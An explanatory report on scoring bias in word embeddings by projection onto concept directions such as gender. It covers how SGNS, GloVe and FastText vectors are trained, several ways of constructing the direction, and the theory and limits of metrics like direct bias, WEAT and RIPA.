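# Measuring bias in word embeddings by projection onto a concept direction, and how far the scores can be trusted

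## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to call a word in it biased?

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. It learns stereotypes in the text along with the meanings of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes the best-known case. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took vectors learned from news text, subtracted "man" from "computer programmer", added "woman", and found that the nearest occupation was "homemaker". One way to measure such a stereotype is by how far a word's vector lies along a line from words for men to words for women, called its projection score. The score is easy to compute, but what it measures depends on how the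 vectors were learned.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

Linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth among them, noticed that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi". A reader who meets the word in sentences about garlic, rice and salty leaves, and who has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

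The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Go to every occurrence of a word, look at the four words on either side, and keep a tally. These are some of the textbook's counts from Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. A full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000, and most cells would be zero.

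The dot product compares two rows by multiplying them column by column and adding up the results. For "digital" and "information" it is 5×5 + 1,683×3,982 + 1,670×3,325, or 12,254,481. For "cherry" and "information" it is only 40,716, because their rows rarely have large numbers in the same column.

The dot product is a flawed measure of similarity because it increases with the length of the vectors. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is about 442 for "cherry", 2,371 for "digital" and 5,188 for "information". Frequent words have more neighbours and so longer count vectors. The dot product of "digital" with itself is about 5.6 million, less than half its dot product with "information", so by this measure "digital" is more similar to "information" than to itself.

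Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product and the cosine are equal.

### What SGNS, GloVe and FastText fit

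The embeddings people use in practice are much shorter than a row of counts. They have between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, often 300, and no single position has a clear meaning.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the usual form of the word2vec software. Each word starts with two random vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. When the program finds "jam" near "apricot" in the text, it adjusts the word vector of "apricot" and the neighbour vector of "jam" to raise their dot product. It also draws a few words at random, such as "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and adjusts the vectors to lower the dot products of these words with "apricot". Mikolov and colleagues set the number of random words per real neighbour, k,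 at 5 to 20 for small corpora and as low as 2 to 5 for large ones.

The program never builds a table of counts, but it ends up approximating one. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that if the vectors have enough dimensions, the training objective is at its best when every word w and every neighbour c satisfy

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI is pointwise mutual information, the log of how much more often two words occur together than chance would give:

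PMI(w, c) = log [ count(w, c) × N / (count(w) × count(c)) ]

where N is the number of word-neighbour pairs in the corpus. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, with "nurse" as the word in 1,000 of them and "she" as the neighbour in 10,000. Chance would bring the two together 10 times. If they in fact meet 40 times, their PMI is log 4, about 1.39. If they meet exactly 10 times it is zero, and below that it is negative. The subtraction of log k is the same in every cell, so it drops out when one compares a word's association with "she" to its association with "he".

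"Enough dimensions" is a demanding condition, though. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot exactly reproduce a table that wide. Training therefore produces an approximation, giving more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones. With k = 1, SGNS fell short of the best possible value of its objective by 31% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Some of this compression is probably useful. In a table of raw counts, "car" and "automobile" are unrelated columns, and compression can bring together words that appear in similar contexts.

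Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published GloVe, short for Global Vectors, in 2014. It starts from a table of how often words occur together and fits dot products to the logs of those counts, with an adjustable constant for each word. Some researchers conjecture that these constants settle near the logs of the words' own counts. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) points out that, if so, GloVe and SGNS would in theory give a word the same projection score.

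Neither method has a vector for a word that was missing from the training text, and both have little data for a rare one. FastText, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, extends skip-gram to address this. It splits each word into overlapping runs of three to six characters, learns a vector for each run, and adds these to a vector for the whole word. Markers at the start and end of each word distinguish the pronoun "her" from the letters h-e-r inside "where", which matters when pronouns define the scale. On a German test set, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings rose from 0.61 with plain skip-gram to 0.70. On a set of mostly common English words, the correlation did not rise.

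### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

All three methods produce static word embeddings, in which "mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. Later language models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings. They compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so the two senses of "mouse" get different vectors.

A static embedding gives each word a single vector. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) notes that this makes it fairly simple to compare texts from different periods, but merges the senses of any word that has several. A bias score for "nurse" in a static embedding therefore mixes the noun, meaning a person who cares for patients, with the verb, including its use in "nurse a grudge".

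### What "biased" means

In ordinary speech, calling something biased is a complaint, but the measurement literature often uses the word more neutrally. In this report, a word is biased if it is more strongly associated with one group than with another. Under the precise definition given by Ethayarajh and colleagues, "door" is unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if its entries for those two words in the co-occurrence table are equal. Any inequality counts as bias, whether or not it is welcome. The groups need not be men and women. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, also scored words between "african" and "european" and between "rich" and "poor".

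The thin definition doesn't distinguish between two kinds of word that most people would want to separate. A queen is a woman by definition, but a nurse may be of any gender, so if "nurse" leans toward women, that comes from how people write about nurses. Ethayarajh and colleagues scored both words in SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as "she" and "he". With their signs reversed so that positive scores lean toward women, "queen" scored 0.83 and "nurse" 1.05.

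The stereotyped word scored as more female than the word for a female monarch, so no cut-off on the score could separate stereotyped words from words that are gendered by definition. That distinction has to come from a dictionary or human judges, and it is hard to automate. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to extend a hand-labelled list of gender-specific words, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the resulting list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" and omitted "godfather".

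### The text, the model and the society

A score of 1.05 for "nurse" might measure bias in the training text, the embedding model or the society that produced the text, and the bias can differ among the three.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used Wikipedia's word counts to calculate what each score would be if the vectors reproduced those counts perfectly. The result was 0.19 for "nurse" and 0.37 for "queen". Most of the 1.05 for "nurse" therefore came from the model, meaning the training method and its compression. They attribute this to the fact that vectors also move closer together when words merely share neighbours, so "nurse" can move toward "woman" through other words that appear near both. The model can even reverse a lean. "Architect" leaned slightly toward women in the counts (0.06) and toward men in the vectors (−0.16). These gaps are approximate because the corpus figures depend on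 two estimated constants. They also don't affect every word. Across 200 randomly chosen frequent words, the average size of the lean barely changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the vectors.

Word embeddings reflect society less directly than they reflect the text they are trained on, but there is evidence of a link. Jurafsky and Martin report that Nikhil Garg and colleagues (2018) found that the gender associations of occupation words in twentieth-century text correlate with the share of women who held those jobs, though the embeddings exaggerated the differences. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compares embeddings of tweets from different countries with official statistics on gender gaps, using data from around 2018. The bias of themed word lists tracked some of those gaps, while none of four random word lists explained more than 9% of the variation in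 any gap.

Correlations like these hold across many occupations or countries, but they are much weaker evidence that a single word's score shows what people think. Writers are not a representative sample of people, and they may leave out whatever they take for granted. "Nurse" may also be near "she" either because most nurses in the text were women or because the writers thought nursing was women's work, and the word counts look the same in both cases.

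### Two reasons to measure it

Some people compute bias scores to audit a language system. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) notes that language models tend to reproduce the biases of their training text and sometimes amplify them. As an example of the harm this can cause, Jurafsky and Martin describe a hiring tool that searches for programmers and ranks documents with women's names lower because of its word vectors. An auditor is studying the vectors themselves, so if training raised the score for "nurse" from 0.19 to 1.05, then 1.05 is the right number to report, since the system will use the trained vectors.

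Others want to study attitudes in a body of text, often a historical one. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) notes that digitised archives are appealing for this because they cover periods that no survey or experiment can reach. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), a typical example, tracks year by year how closely words for home, work and politics associate with Japanese words for women and for men. Such studies use the embedding only as an instrument for measuring the text, so the same increase from 0.19 to 1.05 is measurement error. Valentini and colleagues stress this difference between studying bias in a corpus and studying bias in a language model, and ignoring it causes much confusion.

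Auditors have had to develop separate tests for contextual models. Researchers who study texts have more reason to stay with static embeddings. They are usually asking about a corpus as a whole, and a static embedding summarizes all of a word's uses in that corpus in one vector. They can also train the vectors from scratch on that corpus alone, whereas a contextual model has usually already been trained on other text, much of it modern. *DHPLT* (2026), a release of multilingual corpora for studying changes in meaning, includes a separate SGNS model for each language and period, and notes that static models are still often used because they are simple and need little computing power.

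According to *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), contextual embeddings have already replaced static ones as the usual tool for tracking changes in meaning. The Ottoman study describes recent work that adapts a contextual model to classical Chinese. According to the same study, using these models on old texts requires such adaptation, along with checks against expert judgment or outside historical evidence. Work with contextual embeddings can still end up with one vector per word. *From sunblock to softblock* averages each word's contextual vectors over a sample of its occurrences, which makes them static again.

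## How is a concept direction built, and how is a word scored on it?

An auditor and a historian can both score words by choosing anchor words for the two ends of a concept, subtracting the vectors at one end from those at the other to get a direction, and measuring how far each target word lies along it. Versions of this method differ in how they combine the anchors and handle vector lengths.

### One anchor pair

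The simplest concept direction comes from a single anchor pair. Subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", then divide the result by its own length:

g = (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

The double bars mean length, so g always has length 1. The projection score of a target word w is its dot product with g:

score(w) = w · g

Geometrically, the score is the position where a perpendicular from the word's vector meets the line through g. A positive score means the word leans toward women, because "she" comes first in the subtraction.

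Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let she = (1, 2) and he = (2, 1). The difference she − he is (−1, 1), which has length √2, so the unit vector in that direction is g = (−1, 1)/√2. If nurse = (1, 3), its score is (−1 + 3)/√2, or about 1.41. If surgeon = (3, 1), its score is about −1.41.

Now take a third word at (0.1, 0.3). It points in exactly the same direction as "nurse" but is a tenth as long, and it scores only 0.14. The cosine version of the score removes this difference by dividing by the word's length:

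cos(w, g) = (w · g) / ‖w‖

| Word | Vector | Projection score | Cosine with g | Difference of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 3) | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| surgeon | (3, 1) | −1.41 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| short word | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Many researchers first rescale every word vector to length 1, which makes the two scores equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the original lengths, so "nurse" could score 1.05 on Wikipedia, whereas a cosine can't exceed 1. Scores from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

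The last column of the table needs no direction at all. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.99 and with "he" 0.71, and the difference is 0.28. This looks like a separate measure, but Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit, shows that it is a projection too. Once all vectors have length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and w · she − w · he is the same as w · (she − he). Therefore

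difference of cosines = cos(w, g) × ‖she − he‖

with both anchors rescaled to length 1. In the example the rescaled anchors are 0.63 apart, and 0.45 × 0.63 = 0.28. The same holds for sets of anchors if one averages the rescaled vectors in each set.

The multiplier is the same for every target word, so the cosine and the difference of cosines always rank words in the same order. But if "she" and "he" have more similar vectors in one corpus than in another, every difference of cosines will be smaller in the first corpus, even if the target words make the same angles with the concept direction in both.

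The lengths of the anchors can also matter. In the example, "she" and "he" are equally long. If "she" pointed the same way but were twice as long, at (2, 4), the difference would become (0, 3) and the direction (0, 1), and "surgeon" would score +1, on the women's side. Rescaling the anchors to equal length before subtracting them restores the original direction.

### Averaging several anchors

A direction built from a single word pair also reflects differences between the words that are unrelated to the concept. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and that "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" has no matching use. Combining several pairs should partly cancel these differences.

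One way is to average the differences. With women's words f₁ to fₙ and men's words m₁ to mₙ, compute

(1/n) × [(f₁ − m₁) + (f₂ − m₂) + … + (fₙ − mₙ)]

and rescale the result to length 1. Another is to average each set first and subtract the averages:

mean(f) − mean(m)

Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), who present *VERB*, a visual tool for comparing these constructions, note that the second method doesn't require pairs or equal numbers of words on each side.

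If each word belongs to exactly one pair, averaging the differences between paired words gives the same direction as subtracting one group's average from the other's, because both methods add and subtract the same vectors. How the words are paired therefore doesn't matter, so matching "she" with "father" and "mother" with "he" gives the same direction as matching "she" with "he" and "mother" with "father". The two methods can give different directions if a researcher rescales each difference to length 1 before averaging, uses one word in several pairs, or adds a word that has no partner.

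### The first principal component

Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Write dᵢ for the difference fᵢ − mᵢ. The first principal component is the unit vector u that makes

(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · dₙ)²

as large as possible. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) describes this as a more robust estimate than a single pair.

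Their paper has two versions of this step. One applies PCA to the ten differences. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both words and applies PCA to the resulting twenty vectors. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) shows that the midpoint version is ordinary PCA on a specially prepared table. The two versions agree because, measured from the midpoint, the woman's word is at d/2 and the man's word is at −d/2, where d is the pair's original difference, so both lie on the line of d.

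The two versions agree unless the software centres its input, as PCA programs commonly do by first subtracting the average of all the vectors. Centring is harmless in the midpoint version, where the average is already zero, but it removes what the differences have in common. For example, the differences (−1, 1) and (−1.2, 0.8) point in nearly the same direction. Their average is (−1.1, 0.9), and subtracting it leaves (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The first principal component is now (1, 1)/√2, almost at right angles to both differences, and "nurse" and "surgeon" get the same score, 2.83. Rathore and colleagues say that the differences do not need centring, and this example shows that centring them can destroy the measurement. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) lists PCA on differences and PCA on midpoint-centred words as separate methods, and centring could make them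 differ.

Even when PCA is done correctly, it can give a different direction from the average of the differences. The two directions coincide if all the differences are parallel. Otherwise PCA gives more weight to pairs whose words are far apart, because it squares each term. Squaring also discards the sign, so entering one pair backwards, as "he" minus "she", changes the average but not the principal component. The component also has no built-in positive end, so the researcher has to choose the sign that makes it point toward women.

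*The SAME score* (2022) compared cosines with the first principal component to cosines with the average difference across a range of models. The two directions differed in practice, and the difference was associated with a poorer match between the PCA-based scores and other measures of the models' bias. The average therefore seems the safer default for scoring words. It also corresponds to the difference of cosines. PCA has an advantage when removing a concept that may span more than one direction, because it can supply a second and third component.

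### The normal of a classifier

The remaining construction fits a linear support vector machine to the anchors, which finds the flat boundary that separates women's words from men's words with the widest possible gap. The concept direction is the normal of that boundary, the line at right angles to it. Like the difference between averages, this method requires two labelled sets of words, but the words need not be paired.

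With one word on each side, the normal is the direction of their difference. With more words, it can differ from the direction between the two groups' averages, because the classifier's boundary is chosen to separate the groups as well as possible and depends on the anchors nearest to it. Suppose we add a woman's word at (0, 6) and a man's word at (3, 0) to the earlier example. Both are much farther from the boundary than "she" and "he", so the boundary does not move and "surgeon" still scores −1.41. But the difference between the averages becomes (−2, 3.5), and "surgeon" scores only −0.62 on that direction.

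### What Bolukbasi and colleagues found in news text

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. They kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and rescaled their vectors to length 1. They then projected occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she", leaving out those such as "businesswoman" whose spelling indicates gender. The occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. Those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain.

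To find out whether people shared these associations, the researchers asked ten American crowd workers to rate how stereotyped each occupation was. The ratings agreed moderately with the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean an identical order). Projections from GloVe vectors trained on web pages agreed more closely with the Google News scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the ordering was not peculiar to word2vec or to news.

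They also used the direction to generate analogies, by finding word pairs whose vector difference is nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". These included sewing-carpentry and nurse-surgeon. For 29 of the 150 analogies, at least five of ten workers judged that the pair reflected a gender stereotype.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested ten anchor pairs one at a time. Crowd workers had suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotyped gender, such as "sewing". For the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind, half female and half male, the test checked whether each word was closer to the female or the male anchor. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as checking the sign of the projection score. The pair "she" and "he" classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly. The figures were 75% and 87% for "Mary"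 and "John", and 84% and 75% for "female" and "male".

On the paper's gender direction, both "female" and "male" had positive scores, though "female" scored higher. The paper speculates that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason. Whatever the cause, a score of zero is not a natural boundary between women's words and men's words, so it is safer to compare words with each other than with zero.

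#### Direct bias

To summarize a whole embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias. Choose a set N of words that ought to be neutral, and average the size of their cosines with the gender direction:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here |N| is the number of words in the set, and the sum runs over all of them. The vertical bars around the cosine drop its sign, so "nurse" and "surgeon" do not cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. For "nurse" and "surgeon" in the two-dimensional example, direct bias is 0.45 with c = 1. It falls to 0.20 with c = 2, because squaring shrinks numbers between 0 and 1, and shrinks the smaller ones proportionally more. With c = 0, every word with any lean counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this strictest setting for cases such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.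 But nearly every learned vector has some overlap with any given direction, so almost any unaltered embedding would get the maximum score at c = 0.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, and takes this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The score was computed with c = 1, which makes it the average absolute cosine between the occupations and the gender direction. A random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations' average is less than twice what random vectors would give. But random vectors would not put nurse and receptionist at one end and captain at the other, so the ordering of the words is stronger evidence of bias than the size of the average.

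Bolukbasi and colleagues also defined indirect bias, which measures how much of the similarity between two gender-neutral words may come from gender. They removed the gender component from both vectors, rescaled the results to length 1, and calculated the share of the original similarity that was lost. That share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball".

#### Is one direction enough?

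All of this assumes that gender lies mostly along one line. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first principal component of the ten pair differences explained most of the variance, far more than the first component of ten random vectors did. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) also found roughly one important gender direction, and any others were hard to distinguish from random directions.

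Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found a somewhat weaker concentration, with the first component explaining about 48% of the variance in their pair differences and the first five together explaining nearly 80%. When they removed the first component from all word vectors in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, direct bias dropped to almost zero in all three. This drop is less informative than it seems, because direct bias measures projection onto the gender direction, and if that direction is the first component, removing it leaves no projection to measure.

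The other test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares the differences of cosines of two groups of target words, such as science words and art words. Removing the first component did not eliminate the WEAT effect, and removing further components changed it unevenly. A difference of cosines is a projection onto the difference between the anchor averages, so WEAT would also have fallen to about zero if that difference had lain entirely along the first component. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites a stronger claim by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. This is compatible with gendered pairs sharing one prominent direction, but a projection score measures only the gender information that lies along the chosen direction.

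### Sentiment, class, size and warmth

The same arithmetic can be used for concepts other than gender. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) built 732 directions from pairs of opposites such as "clean" and "dirty" or "respectful" and "disrespectful". They took the pairs from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and had crowd workers confirm that each pair were opposites. For each direction, they subtracted the average vector for one end from the average vector for the other, then scored words by their cosine with the result.

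One test of the method used sentiment, where scores can be checked against human ratings. With ten positive and ten negative anchors, such as "lovely" and "horrible", plain subtraction scored a randomly chosen positive word above a randomly chosen negative one 92.2% of the time. This was slightly better than the best of three more elaborate methods, which reached 91.0%. The result depended on the anchors, and with only one pair it ranged from 67.2% for "happy" and "evil" to 92.4% for "good" and "bad".

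Sociologists have used the same construction for class and race. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) rescaled all vectors to length 1, then averaged the differences between paired words such as "rich" and "poor", or "black" and "white". They also asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, on scales from 0 to 100. On Google News vectors, the gender projections had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. Across four embeddings, the correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60, and those for race ranged from 0.70 in news to 0.17 in digitised books. The 0.17 may be low partly because they had converted the book text to lower case, which left only four of the six word pairs for race usable. These figures are from the 2018 preprint, and the 2019 journal version gives somewhat different ones for class and race.

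Their music example shows that a score can reflect a common association even when that association is a poor guide to history. Opera scored as white and upper-class, and jazz as African American and upper-class. Techno scored as white, and the survey respondents also rated it as white, although music historians trace it partly to African American artists in Detroit.

Kozlowski and colleagues also calculated that the gender direction accounted for 0.57% of the variation among all words in the Google News vectors. An average direction in 300 dimensions accounts for 0.33%, and the best possible one accounted for only 3.65%. Gender is thus a small part of what these vectors encode, even though the order of words along the gender direction agrees well with people's ratings.

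Psychologists have tried physical properties too. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, wanted to capture the fact that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. A single overall similarity between two vectors cannot express this, but separate projections onto a size direction and a danger direction can. For size they took "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other, and averaged all nine differences between them. (This is the difference between the two averages again, since each word appears three times.)

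Across 52 such tests in GloVe vectors, the median correlation between projection scores and human ratings was 0.47. Each test paired a category with a property and used ratings from 25 people. The correlation was highest for names rated by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities rated by cost (−0.15), where the method failed. Raters agreed closely in most tests, so disagreement among them does not explain such failures. A direction that works for one concept and category may therefore fail for another, and each new use needs its own check.

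Grand and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction is necessary. When they projected words onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge" alone, or onto the average of the opposite words alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. This makes sense if "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. Their vectors would then share much that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it.

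The stereotype content model, from social psychology, holds that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, built a direction for each, using the first principal component of 15 differences between opposites, such as "sociable" and "unsociable" for warmth or "able" and "unable" for competence. With both directions, one can plot any group by warmth and competence. They used the directions to reduce bias in word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch, and evaluated how well the altered vectors preserved neighbourhoods and analogies. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a word's warmth score would match people's judgments.

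### The same arithmetic inside language models

Researchers now apply these constructions to hidden states, the vectors a language model computes for a text at each layer. A word's score then applies to a single occurrence rather than to the word throughout the corpus. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, fed ten models pairs of short texts such as "He is" and "She is", averaged the final-layer vectors of each text, and took the first principal component of the differences. They then subtracted each hidden state's projection onto that direction while the model was running. Such interventions against one bias often made another worse or made the model less coherent. *Is She Even Relevant?* instead used the normal of a linear classifier as the direction, in a Dutch BERT model trained from scratch. The classifier was trained on up to 200 occurrences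 of each gendered word and eventually sorted more than 92% of occurrences correctly. The study then projected the vectors of professions in sentences such as "She is a plumber" onto this direction. Stereotypically male professions often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun.

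## What does the score say about the text, and what does it miss?

The projection score has an exact meaning in terms of word counts only in an idealised embedding. In such an embedding, the score of "nurse" between "she" and "he" is proportional to the log of how many times more likely "nurse" is to appear near "she" than near "he". Ethayarajh and colleagues derived this in 2019 for the relational inner product association (RIPA), their version of the score, which keeps the target vector's original length. Vectors from real training runs depart from this ideal, so a score can be much larger than the counts support, and a score of zero does not rule out bias.

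### From a dot product to a ratio of probabilities

Write w for the target word's vector, and x and y for the vectors of "she" and "he". Then

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

Levy and Goldberg's formula applies to the dot product of a word vector with a neighbour vector, the second vector that SGNS learns for each word. If x is "she" and x′ is its neighbour vector, the formula is w · x′ = PMI(w, x) − log k.

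RIPA multiplies word vectors by other word vectors, so the derivation needs a link between the two kinds. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that every neighbour vector equals the word vector times the same positive constant, λ. Then w · x = (w · x′)/λ, and the top of the fraction becomes

w · (x − y) = (1/λ) × [PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y)] = (1/λ) × log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

Here p(w|x) is the share of x's neighbours that are w. The subtraction cancels both log k terms and the overall frequency of the target word.

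The same substitution works for the bottom of the fraction:

‖x − y‖² = D/λ, where D = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

Dividing one by the other gives

RIPA(w) = log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)] / √(λD)

The target word does not appear in D, so for a given anchor pair every target's log ratio is divided by the same number.

In the earlier corpus of a million word-neighbour pairs, "she" has 10,000 neighbours, and 40 of them are "nurse". If "he" has 20,000 neighbours and 20 of them are "nurse", the probabilities are 0.4% for "she" and 0.1% for "he". Their ratio is 4, and its log is 1.39. If λ is 1 and the two anchor vectors are 2 apart, "nurse" scores 0.69. The score isn't affected by "he" being twice as common as "she", because each probability is a share of that anchor's own neighbours. A word scores zero when the two shares are equal.

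*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers a theory that helps explain why such a ratio can isolate gender. It models each word as a list of two-valued attributes, and the log of how often two words occur together as a sum with one term per attribute. If "she" and "he" differ only in gender, subtracting one word's sum from the other's leaves only the gender term. But "woman" and "guy" also differ in formality, so a direction built from them would mix gender with formality.

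### How well the conditions hold

The formula for SGNS assumes perfect reconstruction, which real embeddings never achieve. It also assumes that the program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec first raises the frequencies to the power 0.75. If everything else were ideal, this would add a quarter of log [p(x)/p(y)] to every target's log ratio, which is a shift of 0.17 toward men in the example above. The words would stay in the same order, but zero would no longer mean balance.

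The assumption that neighbour vectors are scaled copies of word vectors is more doubtful. Mimno and Thompson's *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017) examined SGNS vectors trained on a sample of Wikipedia. The word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and the neighbour vectors pointed almost the opposite way. *Analogies Explained* (2019) shows mathematically why the two sets can't be equal. If they were, one could compute the vectors' squared lengths from the PMI table, and in typical corpora some would be negative, which is impossible. Scaling by a positive λ doesn't remove the problem, because it leaves the signs unchanged.

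*Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2019) derives the result in its title by modelling word vectors as random draws. In that model, about half of the coordinates contribute with opposite signs to the dot product of two word vectors and to the PMI of the two words, so RIPA would not match the log ratio.

The derivation needs only the difference between the anchors to keep its direction when neighbour vectors replace word vectors, which is less than it assumes. Much of the opposition that Mimno and Thompson found is common to the whole vocabulary, so subtracting "he" from "she" removes that part. Reflections in half of the dimensions would not cancel in this way. A revised version of the paper behind the derivation, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018), explicitly rules out such reflections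 and describes its conditions as idealised.

That paper also tested the formula for the distance between two words. In SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia, squared distances correlated at 0.50 with the values the theory predicts from counts. The theory therefore describes a real tendency, but it poorly predicts the exact distance between any two vectors.

For GloVe, the adjustable constants stay in the formula, and the log ratio becomes

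log [p(w, x) / p(w, y)] − b(x) + b(y)

where b(x) and b(y) are the constants for the anchors. If they equal the logs of the anchors' counts, this is the same log ratio as for SGNS. If they don't, every target word shifts by the same amount, so differences between words keep their meaning but zero does not. In another respect GloVe fits the theory better, since Mimno and Thompson found that its two sets of vectors are roughly noisy copies of each other.

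### WEAT and the frequency of the anchors

The best-known alternative to RIPA is WEAT, which uses cosines. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced it, modelling it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words or pictures. WEAT takes two groups of target words, X and Y, such as women's names and men's names, and two sets of anchor words, A and B, such as family words and career words. Each target word gets a difference of cosines:

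s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over A and b over B. The test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y. To judge significance, the researcher reassigns the target words to the two groups at random many times, and counts how often the statistic comes out at least as large.

WEAT also has an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Because of this division, the effect size doesn't show how large the scores are. With one target word in each group, scores of 0.28 and −0.28 give an effect size of 2, and so do scores of 0.01 and −0.01.

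Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, in an ideal SGNS embedding, an unbiased word gets a difference of cosines of zero only if both anchors are equally frequent. For one anchor on each side, the argument runs as follows:

1. An unbiased word has equal entries for "she" and "he" in the PMI table, so its dot products with the two anchors are equal. Call this shared value d.
2. Its difference of cosines is therefore (d/‖w‖) × (1/‖x‖ − 1/‖y‖).
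3. Unless d happens to be zero, this is zero only when the anchors have vectors of equal length.
4. In the ideal embedding, ‖x‖² = [PMI(x, x) − log k]/λ. If every word is equally likely to appear near another copy of itself, with probability ρ, then PMI(x, x) = log ρ − log p(x). The length then depends only on the anchor's frequency, so equal lengths require equal frequencies.

The assumption in the last step holds only approximately. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* reports a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it appears near another occurrence of itself, among randomly chosen Wikipedia words that do so at least once.

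The projection score and the difference of cosines can disagree about whether a word leans toward one gender. Suppose she = (1, 2), he = (4, 2) and the target word is (0, 1). The difference she − he is (−3, 0), which is at right angles to the target, so the projection score is 0. "She" and "he" both have a dot product of 2 with the target, but their lengths are √5 and √20, so their cosines with it are 0.89 and 0.45. The difference of cosines is therefore 0.45 toward women.

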